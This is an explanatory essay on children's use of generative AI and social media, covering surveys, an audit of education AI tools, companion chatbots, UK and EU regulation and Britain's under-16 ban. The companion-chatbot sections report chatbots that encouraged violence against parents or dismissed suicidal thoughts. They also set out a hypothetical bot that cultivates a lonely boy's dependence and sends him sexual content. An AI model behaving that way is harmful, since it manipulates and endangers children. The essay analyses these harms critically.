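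Sixty interviews can reveal a problem like this but cannot show how many children have it. The project also left out non-users and everyone under 13. A later consultation, 5Rights Foundation's *Me & AI*, gathered the views of more than 1,100 children in 49 countries for a UN dialogue on AI, but it was not a representative survey either.

EU Kids Online's *European children's use and understanding of generative AI* (February 2026) draws on a survey of 25,592 children aged 9 to 16 in 17 countries and interviews with 244 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in 15 countries. Elisabeth Staksrud and Giovanna Mascheroni led the work. Livingstone founded EU Kids Online and commented on the report for the press, but she is not one of its seven authors.

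About seven in ten of the children used generative AI. *Protecting children in the age of AI*, an article by the UN information office UNRIC, gives a range from 40% in Ireland to 94% in Austria. Many children had never decided to start using it. For example, a Serbian teenager quoted in LSE's *New report underlines how AI is already a major part of childhood* (2026) first met a chatbot when it appeared in Snapchat after an update. Children used AI mainly to do schoolwork faster and more easily. Some trusted it more than Wikipedia, especially younger children and those with weaker digital skills, while more skilled children checked its answers against other sources.

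Only 15% had used AI to get advice on health and fitness, or to share worries and get support. This figure does not show how many children confide in a chatbot, because it includes those who only asked for fitness advice. The headline figure may be too low, because children who do not realise that AI wrote the summary above their search results will not report using it. It also does not distinguish children who tried AI once in the past month from those who talk to it every night.

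Livingstone said that AI was reshaping children's lives "but not equally", which fits the finding that children from better-off families were more likely to use it. Mariya Stoilova, a co-author, said that children were asking for guidance, skills and safeguards instead of bans. This is useful evidence of what they want, but teenagers who rely on a tool for homework are unlikely to ask anyone to take it away. Some interviewees, though, called for immediate action against what they saw as uncontrolled development.

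### Auditing the tools used in education

Children seldom notice trackers, so surveys and interviews can miss them. In *A child rights audit of GenAI in EdTech*, Atabey, Ringmar Sylwander and Livingstone (2025) therefore directly examined five products that children or teachers use in education: Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters; Grammarly, a writing assistant; MagicSchool AI, made for schools; Copilot, Microsoft's general assistant; and Mind's Eye.

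For the audit, the researchers walked through each tool as a user would to see how it worked in practice, analysed the companies' policies to see what each company tells users about their data, and consulted children, educators and experts from around the world. They then assessed the tools and the claims made for them against the UNCRC and General comment No. 25.

According to 5Rights Foundation's summary, the companies' data practices were opaque, so a school would struggle to tell its pupils where their information went. The researchers found nudges, advertising and commercial tracking, including by advertisers from adult websites. They concluded that all five tools undermined children's rights to privacy and to protection from commercial exploitation, and that the companies had largely left children out of design and evaluation.

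The tools may help with creativity, communication and accessibility, but many of the claimed benefits were unproven. Evidence was especially limited for younger children and children with disabilities. The audit did not measure learning, so it does not show whether the tools teach. Livingstone told UNRIC that AI-assisted learning can help overcome disadvantages linked to some disabilities. She said of AI's benefits more generally, "It's promising, but I'm not going to say it's beneficial as of yet."

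Five hand-picked products cannot represent the whole market, and details can go out of date as companies update their software. Finding a tracker also does not show what the advertiser did with the data. But anyone with the right browser tools can check for trackers, so this finding relies less than most on trust in the centre, which is partly funded by a campaigning body.

The audit builds on the team's earlier work on education technology and school data, which raised the same problem of consent. Teenagers who dislike an app's terms can in principle delete it, unless their teacher has set homework on it.

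### Livingstone on companion chatbots

Character.AI is better known for companionship than for help with schoolwork. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews media for families, told the US Senate that AI companions are chatbots whose main purpose is to meet social needs, such as friendship, romance or mental health support (Torney (2025), in *Testimony of Robbie Torney*). They usually have a persona and tend to be very affirming. Australia's online safety regulator found that 8% of 10- to 17-year-olds had used an AI companion, while 79% had used an AI companion or assistant, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026).

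The latest British figures come from Ofcom, the communications regulator, which surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September 2026. Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) reports that 81% of the children who go online had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Of these users, 53% had used one for schoolwork and 9% (about 7% of all online children) for company or someone to talk to. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* applies the 81% figure to ages 11 to 17. It also reports that 64% of adults had used a chatbot and that 35% of child users did so daily.

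In a 2025 survey of 1,000 British children by the charity Internet Matters, 35% of those who used chatbots said that talking to one was like talking to a friend (Internet Matters, *New report reveals how risky and unchecked AI chatbots are the new go-to for millions of children*). Such results depend heavily on how the question is worded, because a child can open a chatbot for help with fractions, stay to talk about a falling-out, and never think of it as company.

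Livingstone is cautious about companion chatbots. She told UNRIC that nobody yet knows whether talking to them changes children's understanding of what a human is, or whether it damages their mental health in ways that will appear in 10 or 20 years. She said she had seen no decline in young people's critical thinking, let alone one caused by AI. She was firmer about data, and criticised the way large language models are "hoovering up" what children write without consent or any regard for the fact that it comes from children.

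She also sat on the scientific panel that reviewed the evidence for the British government's 2026 guidance on screen use by under-fives, though this does not mean she wrote it. The guidance advises parents to keep young children away from AI tools, toys and chatbots, including those made for them, until more is known. This advice is precautionary, and children that young have little to lose by waiting.

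### Where a chatbot fits in the 4Cs

Suppose a lonely 14-year-old boy talks every evening to a character in a companion app. It remembers his bad days, says it missed him, and sends a notification when he stays away. One night it writes something sexual, though most nights its messages contain nothing that a moderator would remove.

The sexual message is a content risk, and a filter might catch it. But that category was designed for material that exists before the child arrives, and here the software writes each line in reply to him. The evenings as a whole look more like a contact risk. A girl in the ySKILLS interviews, who was 10 when an abuser groomed her, listed the warning signs, and the first was a person who says your friends are horrible and claims to be all you need. A chatbot can produce the same sentences, but it has no plan to abuse him, and in the 4Cs a contact risk comes from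 an adult.

The contract category explains why the notification arrives. The company earns money from subscriptions, advertising or data, so it benefits when a boy confides in its chatbot every night. Its terms of service may let it keep everything he has said. If he builds a character based on a classmate and humiliates it in front of friends, there is a conduct risk too.

The case falls under content, contact and contract, which the scheme allows because one product may carry several risks. But the definition of contact, an adult who approaches a child, needs to include a system that behaves like a person. The contract category is meant to expose the business that encourages the boy's attachment. A fifth C for companionship would be easier to remember, but it would separate the attachment from that business.

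Dependence would be hard to measure even if the scheme were reworded. Surveys record whether a child has seen a violent image or received a cruel message, but dependence is not a single event. Ofcom's *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper published with the survey, considers risks that arise from how a conversation develops over time. Researchers would need to ask how long the boy talks, whether he sees his friends less than he did in the spring, and what happens when he tries to stop. Testers would have to run conversations over weeks, because every message he received could pass a check on its own.

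### The case for stricter limits

Livingstone generally wants companies to be made to redesign a risky product before anyone excludes children from it. Torney told the Senate that "minor tweaks or voluntary industry commitments" would not be enough for companions, because the platforms profit from emotional dependence. Design-based regulation is difficult to apply to companions. A video app still works with private accounts and no autoplay, but little of a companion remains if it stops expressing affection, remembering confidences and asking the child to come back.

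The rights argument for keeping children on social media is also weaker for companion chatbots, because banning them would not cut a teenager off from friends, campaigns and other people's ideas, as a social media ban does. He could still ask a general chatbot about the French Revolution. Firmino and Vosloo (2025), in *The risky new world of tech's friendliest bots*, describe reports of companions that encouraged violence against parents or dismissed a teenager's suicidal thoughts. These reports do not show how often such harm occurs, but a company would need good evidence of benefit to justify the risk, and the long-term studies Livingstone wants will take years. UNICEF's *When AI becomes a friend* (2026) calls for regulation that prevents harm instead of reacting to it.

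The main objection is that a ban on companion apps could miss much of the behaviour. A lonely boy can have the same conversation with the chatbot he uses for homework, and may switch to it when the companion app asks for his age. A chatbot may also be the only place where some children can say something they cannot say at home, but that is as much a reason to build a confidential service staffed by trained people as it is a reason not to ban companion apps.

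Limiting features would avoid part of this problem. A rule banning chatbots from claiming to love a child, playing a romantic partner or sending messages to bring the child back would cover both companion apps and general assistants. It would go further than the private defaults and impact assessments of child rights by design, because neither the child nor a parent could switch the features on. It would still allow homework help. The rule would need new legislation in Britain, because Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* confirms that some chatbots fall outside the Online Safety Act.

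## Online safety law, age checks and social media bans

For about fifteen years before the Online Safety Act of 2023, British ministers relied mostly on companies to protect children voluntarily, and Livingstone took part in much of that work. The Byron Review of 2008, which the psychologist Tanya Byron wrote for the government, drew on Livingstone's surveys. It led to the UK Council for Child Internet Safety, where ministers, companies and charities agreed on voluntary measures. Livingstone sat on its executive board. She was also specialist adviser to a House of Lords committee for its 2017 report on growing up with the internet, and she chaired LSE's Truth, Trust and Technology Commission, which in 2018 recommended an independent agency to monitor the platforms. The NZ Herald, which interviewed her in 2024, credits her with influencing the Act through her work with Kidron. By then she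 was describing the years of voluntary measures as "wasting two decades".

### What the laws require

The Act covers search engines and services where users share content with one another. They must assess and reduce the risks from illegal content and, if children are likely to use them, from legal content that harms children. Ofcom enforces the Act and writes codes setting out what companies should do. When it published its draft codes for children in 2024, Livingstone told NZ Herald that they would "probably be effective" in reducing children's exposure to pornography and self-harm content. She thought they might also restrain the algorithms that lead a child worried about her weight to videos about cosmetic surgery.

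Livingstone was less hopeful in *The UK shouldn't rush to a social media ban for children* (2026), which Lindsay (2026) reposted as *Children's Needs and Rights*. She acknowledged improvements but found no evidence that teenagers' exposure to harmful content or contacts had fallen. She pointed out that 82% of 10- to 12-year-olds still used social media, despite the platforms' own minimum age of 13. Her priority was to enforce the Act. However, the children's codes had been in effect for only six months when she wrote, too short a time to show that they had failed.

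Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms accessible to children must give them a high level of privacy, safety and security, and must not show them advertising based on profiling. The European Commission's guidelines on these duties, which are set out in Article 28, recommend measures such as making accounts private by default. Livingstone supports this approach. In the EU Kids Online report on age bans, she, Elisabeth Staksrud and Kjartan Ólafsson conclude that their findings support child rights by design, as described in the guidelines.

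Neither law was written with companion chatbots in mind, and the EU's AI Act covers them only in part. Most of its duties apply to "high-risk" systems, but *Regulation is working. That might be the problem* (Posos Devrani, 2026) notes that the Act does not presume a system to be high-risk because children are likely to use it. *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) describes new bans, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The revision also delays the high-risk rules. The new bans do not cover a chatbot that makes a lonely boy depend on it but never produces such material. An older ban on exploiting vulnerabilities due to age might, but only if significant harm is likely. Livingstone's January article calls for timely regulation of generative AI but does not specify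 which law should provide it.

DSIT's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), the UK technology ministry's response to a public consultation, says that most of the chatbots children use already fall under the Online Safety Act and that the government has taken powers to make the rest act on illegal content. The government also plans to stop chatbots from offering under-18s sexual role-play and to require them to impose regular breaks, though breaks don't change what a chatbot says.

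### Counting what companies changed

Livingstone's preference for design rules makes sense only if such rules change how services are designed. Her centre commissioned Steve Wood, a former deputy commissioner at the UK's data protection regulator, to find out whether they do. In *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives*, Wood (2024) recorded each change that four companies had announced to protect children, and sorted the changes into by-default protections, end-user tools, information and support. 5Rights Foundation's *Impact of regulation of children's digital lives* (2026) summarises a second study by Wood, which covered far more services.

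| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2017–2024 | 2024–2026 |
| Services | Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat | 70 platforms, including games and AI chatbots |
| Changes recorded | 128 | 108 |
| Companies that answered Wood's questions | 8 of 50 | 5 |
| Largest category at the four big companies | By-default protections (63 of 128) | End-user tools, led by parental controls |

The number of changes peaked at 42 in 2021, the year the Age Appropriate Design Code began to apply. Wood concludes that regulation drives companies to make important changes. The timing supports this, but bad publicity may also have contributed, because Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked the company's internal research on teenagers that same year. Wood used to work for the regulator that wrote the code, and the second study's call for tougher rules suits the centre's co-funder, 5Rights.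 But the first report lists all 128 changes, so anyone can check them against the companies' announcements.

The move from defaults to tools matters because a tool protects only the children whose parents find it and switch it on. DSIT cites an Ofcom experiment on a mock social media platform in which 95% of participants still had the protective default settings on at the end. Wood says the big companies are shifting responsibility to the child. But the studies count only new changes, so they miss protections already in place. A company that made teenagers' accounts private in 2021 cannot do so again in 2025, and may add tools because it has already set the obvious defaults. Posos Devrani considers this possibility and adds that companies may also favour tools because tools are easy to announce and hard to verify.

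The count treats a private account for every teenager and a new help page as one change each. Companies may announce features that few people use and leave others unannounced. Most importantly, the count does not measure what happened to children. To show that private accounts make children safer, a company could introduce them for half of its new teenage users and compare how many unwanted messages each half receives, though this would measure risk rather than harm. The company would also have to let outsiders see the results.

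Wood therefore recommends treating digital services more like other products. Suppose a company wants its app to show 14-year-olds where their friends are on a live map. Under the model Posos Devrani describes, the company would need Ofcom to approve its risk assessment before launch, the data protection regulator to sign off the use of location data, and an independent body to test and certify the feature. Parliament would also repeal section 49(1) of the Online Safety Act, which treats a company that follows Ofcom's codes as having done its duty, even if it ignores a danger the codes leave out. Wood also wants the Act to cover AI chatbots explicitly, according to LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026).

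This would move the burden of proof from the child to the company. Testing before launch can show that strangers cannot see the map, but not how a 14-year-old will feel after a year of watching her friends meet without her, so the regulator would have to keep collecting evidence after approval. Apps also change constantly, and Ofcom would need many more staff or a narrow definition of "high-risk".

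### The case for an under-16 ban

On 15 June 2026 the British government announced that it would ban social media companies from offering their services to under-16s, following Australia, whose ban began on 10 December 2025. According to DCMS's *Childhood first* (2026), the government will lay the regulations before Parliament on 8 December 2026, and they will take effect on 26 May 2027. Ofcom will publish the list of services covered in May. The government expects it to include YouTube, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat, X and Discord, but not messaging apps or services used mainly for education, health or music.

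The case for such a ban depends on four claims being true: social media seriously harms children, a ban would reduce that harm, the loss to children's rights is acceptable, and design rules would take too long.

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University and the author of *The Anxious Generation* (2024), is the best-known advocate of the claim that social media harms young people. In *Why Some Researchers Think I'm Wrong About Social Media and Mental Illness*, he says that an epidemic of mental illness began around 2012 in five English-speaking countries and that social media is a major cause of it among teenage girls. *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression*, a post on Haidt's newsletter After Babel, attributes the harm to social pressure and addictive design, which pull some teenagers into heavy use and so expose them to social comparison, perfectionism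 and the spread of distress between friends.

Livingstone told NZ Herald that Haidt "is making an overdramatic claim" by singling out technology. She did not deny that it has an effect, and said many young people she interviews feel their phones make their lives worse. But she prefers a longer-term explanation, that young people have increasingly turned their problems inwards since the war. Loneliness and self-harm have risen, while drinking, teenage pregnancy and trouble with the law have fallen. Her explanation fits this mixture of trends better than Haidt's does, but such a slow shift doesn't explain why mental health would worsen in several countries at about the same time.

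The psychologist Candice Odgers goes further in *The great rewiring* (2024), a review of Haidt's book in *Nature*, writing that the causal claim "is not supported by science". She argues that where studies find a link over time, it tends to run the other way, from poor mental health to later social media use. Haidt replies that critics misinterpret his claims and apply the wrong standard of proof, according to The Guardian's *Social media bans for teens* (2025).

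Rebecca Foljambe, a GP who campaigns for a ban, made a similar point about proof to MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Social media age restrictions* (2026). She said doctors did not need experiments on people to accept that smoking causes disease, because the association was strong, consistent and plausible and the smoking came first. Buckingham (2026), in *Ten arguments against a social media ban*, treats the tobacco comparison as a sign of how foolish the debate has become. Foljambe's reasoning is sound, but the evidence on social media does not meet some of her criteria. Smokers get lung cancer many times more often than non-smokers, while much of the research finds small or inconsistent correlations between social media use and wellbeing.

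Techdirt's *Jonathan Haidt's Moral Panic Is As Old As Democracy Itself* reports that a 2024 review by the US National Academies did not find support for the claim that social media changes adolescent health across the population. An effect on a minority could still be severe. In March 2026 a California jury found that Meta and YouTube had addicted a young girl to their platforms (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *In conversation with Jonathan Haidt, author of The Anxious Generation* (2026)). A verdict about one girl does not explain a national trend, but a ban could be justified even without the epidemic Haidt describes, if it prevented serious harm to a minority and its drawbacks were reasonable.

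### Would a ban reduce the harm?

Advocates of a ban have a good reason to want a law instead of leaving the decision to each family. A girl who quits Snapchat alone loses touch with her friends, but if they all leave, she loses much less. Haidt calls this a collective action problem. Frank Young of the parents' charity Parentkind told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that a ban would change the culture even if some children got round it, and that 67% of parents supported one. A ban would also let parents blame the law when they say no.

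Australia is the main test of social media bans. John Q (2026), in *The social media ban that wasn't*, cites the government's figure of 4.7 million accounts banned or deactivated. That is far more than the number of Australians aged 10 to 15, so many children must have had several accounts, and the figure does not show how many stopped using social media. He reports that six weeks into the ban, Australians saw little effect on most children, while the minority who lost their accounts felt left out. If so, the ban had imposed the disadvantage of quitting alone without the benefit of everyone leaving together. But this was a blogger's early impression, and habits may take longer to change. In July 2026, Haidt and two colleagues declared on After Babel that Australia's policy was succeeding.

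The British government also ran a pilot with about 300 teenagers aged 13 to 17. For four weeks, they either lost their social media apps, were limited to 15 minutes a day on each, had an overnight curfew, or carried on as usual. According to DSIT, teenagers under the restrictions generally reported better sleep and concentration, but some felt isolated. The results are promising, but the pilot was short and the families knew what researchers were testing. It could also exaggerate the isolation, since most of the teenagers' friends were presumably still online.

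Some harm may move to services the ban does not cover. Emily Darlington, a Labour MP on the committee, surveyed 500 teenagers in Milton Keynes and found that strangers mostly approached them on YouTube and Roblox. The British ban will cover YouTube, but not online games such as Roblox. The government plans separate rules by May 2027 to stop under-16s from livestreaming or talking to strangers on any service, unless it is satisfied that the service can manage the risk. These rules may do more against grooming than the ban.

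### What children would lose

In the EU Kids Online survey of 29,169 children aged 9 to 16 in 19 countries, 33% said an age ban would make them feel safer online and 45% disagreed. Their concerns included social connection, education and democratic participation. LSE's *Social media bans risk excluding children from important opportunities* (2026) also reports that 45% thought a ban would limit their freedom and rights. This is a large minority, although LSE's press release calls it a majority.

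These answers matter because children have a right to be heard on decisions that affect them. But the answers are weak evidence of whether a ban would work, since a ban could make children safer even if they don't expect to feel safer. British children may also take a different view. The UK government's *New rules to protect children online* (2026) says that two-thirds of the young people in its consultation wanted to keep under-16s off at least some platforms, though consultation respondents are not a representative sample.

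Hillman, in *What We Get Wrong About Children and Social Media*, rejects the way Livingstone's side frames the question. She argues that social media platforms are businesses that extract value from children's attention and data, not neutral places where children exercise their rights. In her view, children's fear of missing out shows how few alternatives adults have left them. Revealing Reality's *Three arguments you'll hear about children and social media* adds that researchers demand rigorous proof of harm but accept the benefits without it.

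The complaint about proof is partly fair, because a survey of what children do online does not measure how much it benefits them. But Livingstone shares much of Hillman's view of the companies. In her January article, she objects that a ban leaves their data practices and algorithms untouched, and asks what else Britain will provide for children. The government has since pointed to £450 million for youth services. Whether this makes up for a lost account depends on the child. EU Kids Online finds that children from poorer homes are more likely to look online for mental health information, and twice as likely as better-off children to seek new contacts. A ban may therefore both harm and benefit these children the most.

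Livingstone also questions setting the limit at 16. She argues that the existing limit of 13 fits the evidence that risk peaks in the early teens, and that older teenagers have a stronger claim to take part in public life, especially if Britain lowers the voting age to 16. The University of Oxford's *Is banning under 16s from social media protection or exclusion* (2026) reports Australian research in which children who lost their accounts found it much harder to get news. Foljambe, however, cited research in which the effects were worst at ages 11 to 13 for girls and 14 to 15 for boys. If that is right, a limit of 13 would not protect boys at the ages when they are most affected.

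### Are design rules too slow?

Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in 2023, but the children's codes took effect only in 2025, and Livingstone doubts that social media have become much safer. The ban will start less than a year after its announcement, but it relies on the same regulator, Ofcom. If Ofcom has not made companies remove 11-year-olds, it may not do better with 15-year-olds, who are harder to tell from adults. Ofcom will be able to fine companies up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and will get an extra £20 million next year.

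Bans and design rules can also overlap. The British ban applies to services where users can see other people's posts and that have either an infinite feed or persuasive features such as likes and recommendation algorithms. Self (2026), in *Under-16s to face social media ban from May 2027*, reports that a platform that drops these features will escape the ban. In effect, companies can either redesign their services or lose their under-16 users, which is close to what Livingstone wants. However, she once said that turning off autoplay "would kill TikTok's business model", so some companies may choose to lose those users rather than redesign.

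The plans for older teenagers are even closer to child rights by design. For 16- and 17-year-olds, autoplay and personalised feeds will be off by default and a curfew will run from midnight to 6am, but they will be able to change all of these settings. If such defaults work at 16, the government needs to explain why they would not work at 15. It says the combination of features poses unique risks to younger children, who are less able to make their own decisions.

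### Age assurance

A ban depends on knowing who is under 16, and Livingstone doubts that companies can determine this well enough. In her January article, she notes that Australia evaluated 61 methods of age assurance and none "got a clean bill of health". She does not reject age checks altogether, and suggests that Britain's checks on pornography sites may have worked better than the age limit of 13 on social media. She asks how the government will enforce a new limit when it has not enforced the old one.

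Age estimates from a photograph of a face can be wrong by one to three years on average, according to The Guardian. This is a serious problem when the limit is 16, because a 17-year-old may be judged to be 15 and a 14-year-old to be 16. In an Internet Matters survey that DSIT cites, 32% of children admitted bypassing an age check, usually with a false birthdate (13%) or someone else's account (9%). Posos Devrani notes that more than a quarter of parents had let their child bypass a check. The government has decided not to ban or age-restrict VPNs, which disguise a user's location.

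Companies can put some of child rights by design into practice without checking ages, by giving every user the same protective defaults, an option that California's act allows. But much of it requires a company to have some idea of who is a child, for example when only adults may change a setting or when the service has to stop unknown adults from messaging children. Wood found that 46 of the 70 platforms used at least one method of age assurance, and that many of the new default protections relied on it.

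Rough estimates of age may be accurate enough for setting defaults but not for deciding who can have an account, because mistakes have different consequences. If a company mistakes a 17-year-old for a 15-year-old, having the account set to private by default is a minor nuisance, while a ban takes the account away. If it mistakes a 14-year-old for an adult, the child gets the unprotected service either way, unless the protections apply to everyone.

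### The evidence still to come

Livingstone wanted Britain to wait for the Australian evaluation. Instead, Britain's ban will start before the most relevant British trial has produced results. For that trial, researchers including Amy Orben of Cambridge planned to limit social media use for about 4,000 Bradford pupils aged 12 to 15, applying the limits to groups of classmates rather than isolated volunteers. They expected the first results in summer 2027. The trial should show whether cutting back together with friends helps, but it tests a daily limit and a night-time curfew rather than a complete ban.

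The Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, will fund nationwide studies of how the ban affects the mental health of tens of thousands of teenagers. DSIT gives no date for the results in its evaluation plans, but says the government can use the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 to change the rules if necessary. Once the ban applies to every under-16, researchers will have no comparable group that is not subject to it. They will need to measure teenagers' mental health before 26 May 2027, or compare children just under 16 with those just over it, many of whom will be in the same class.
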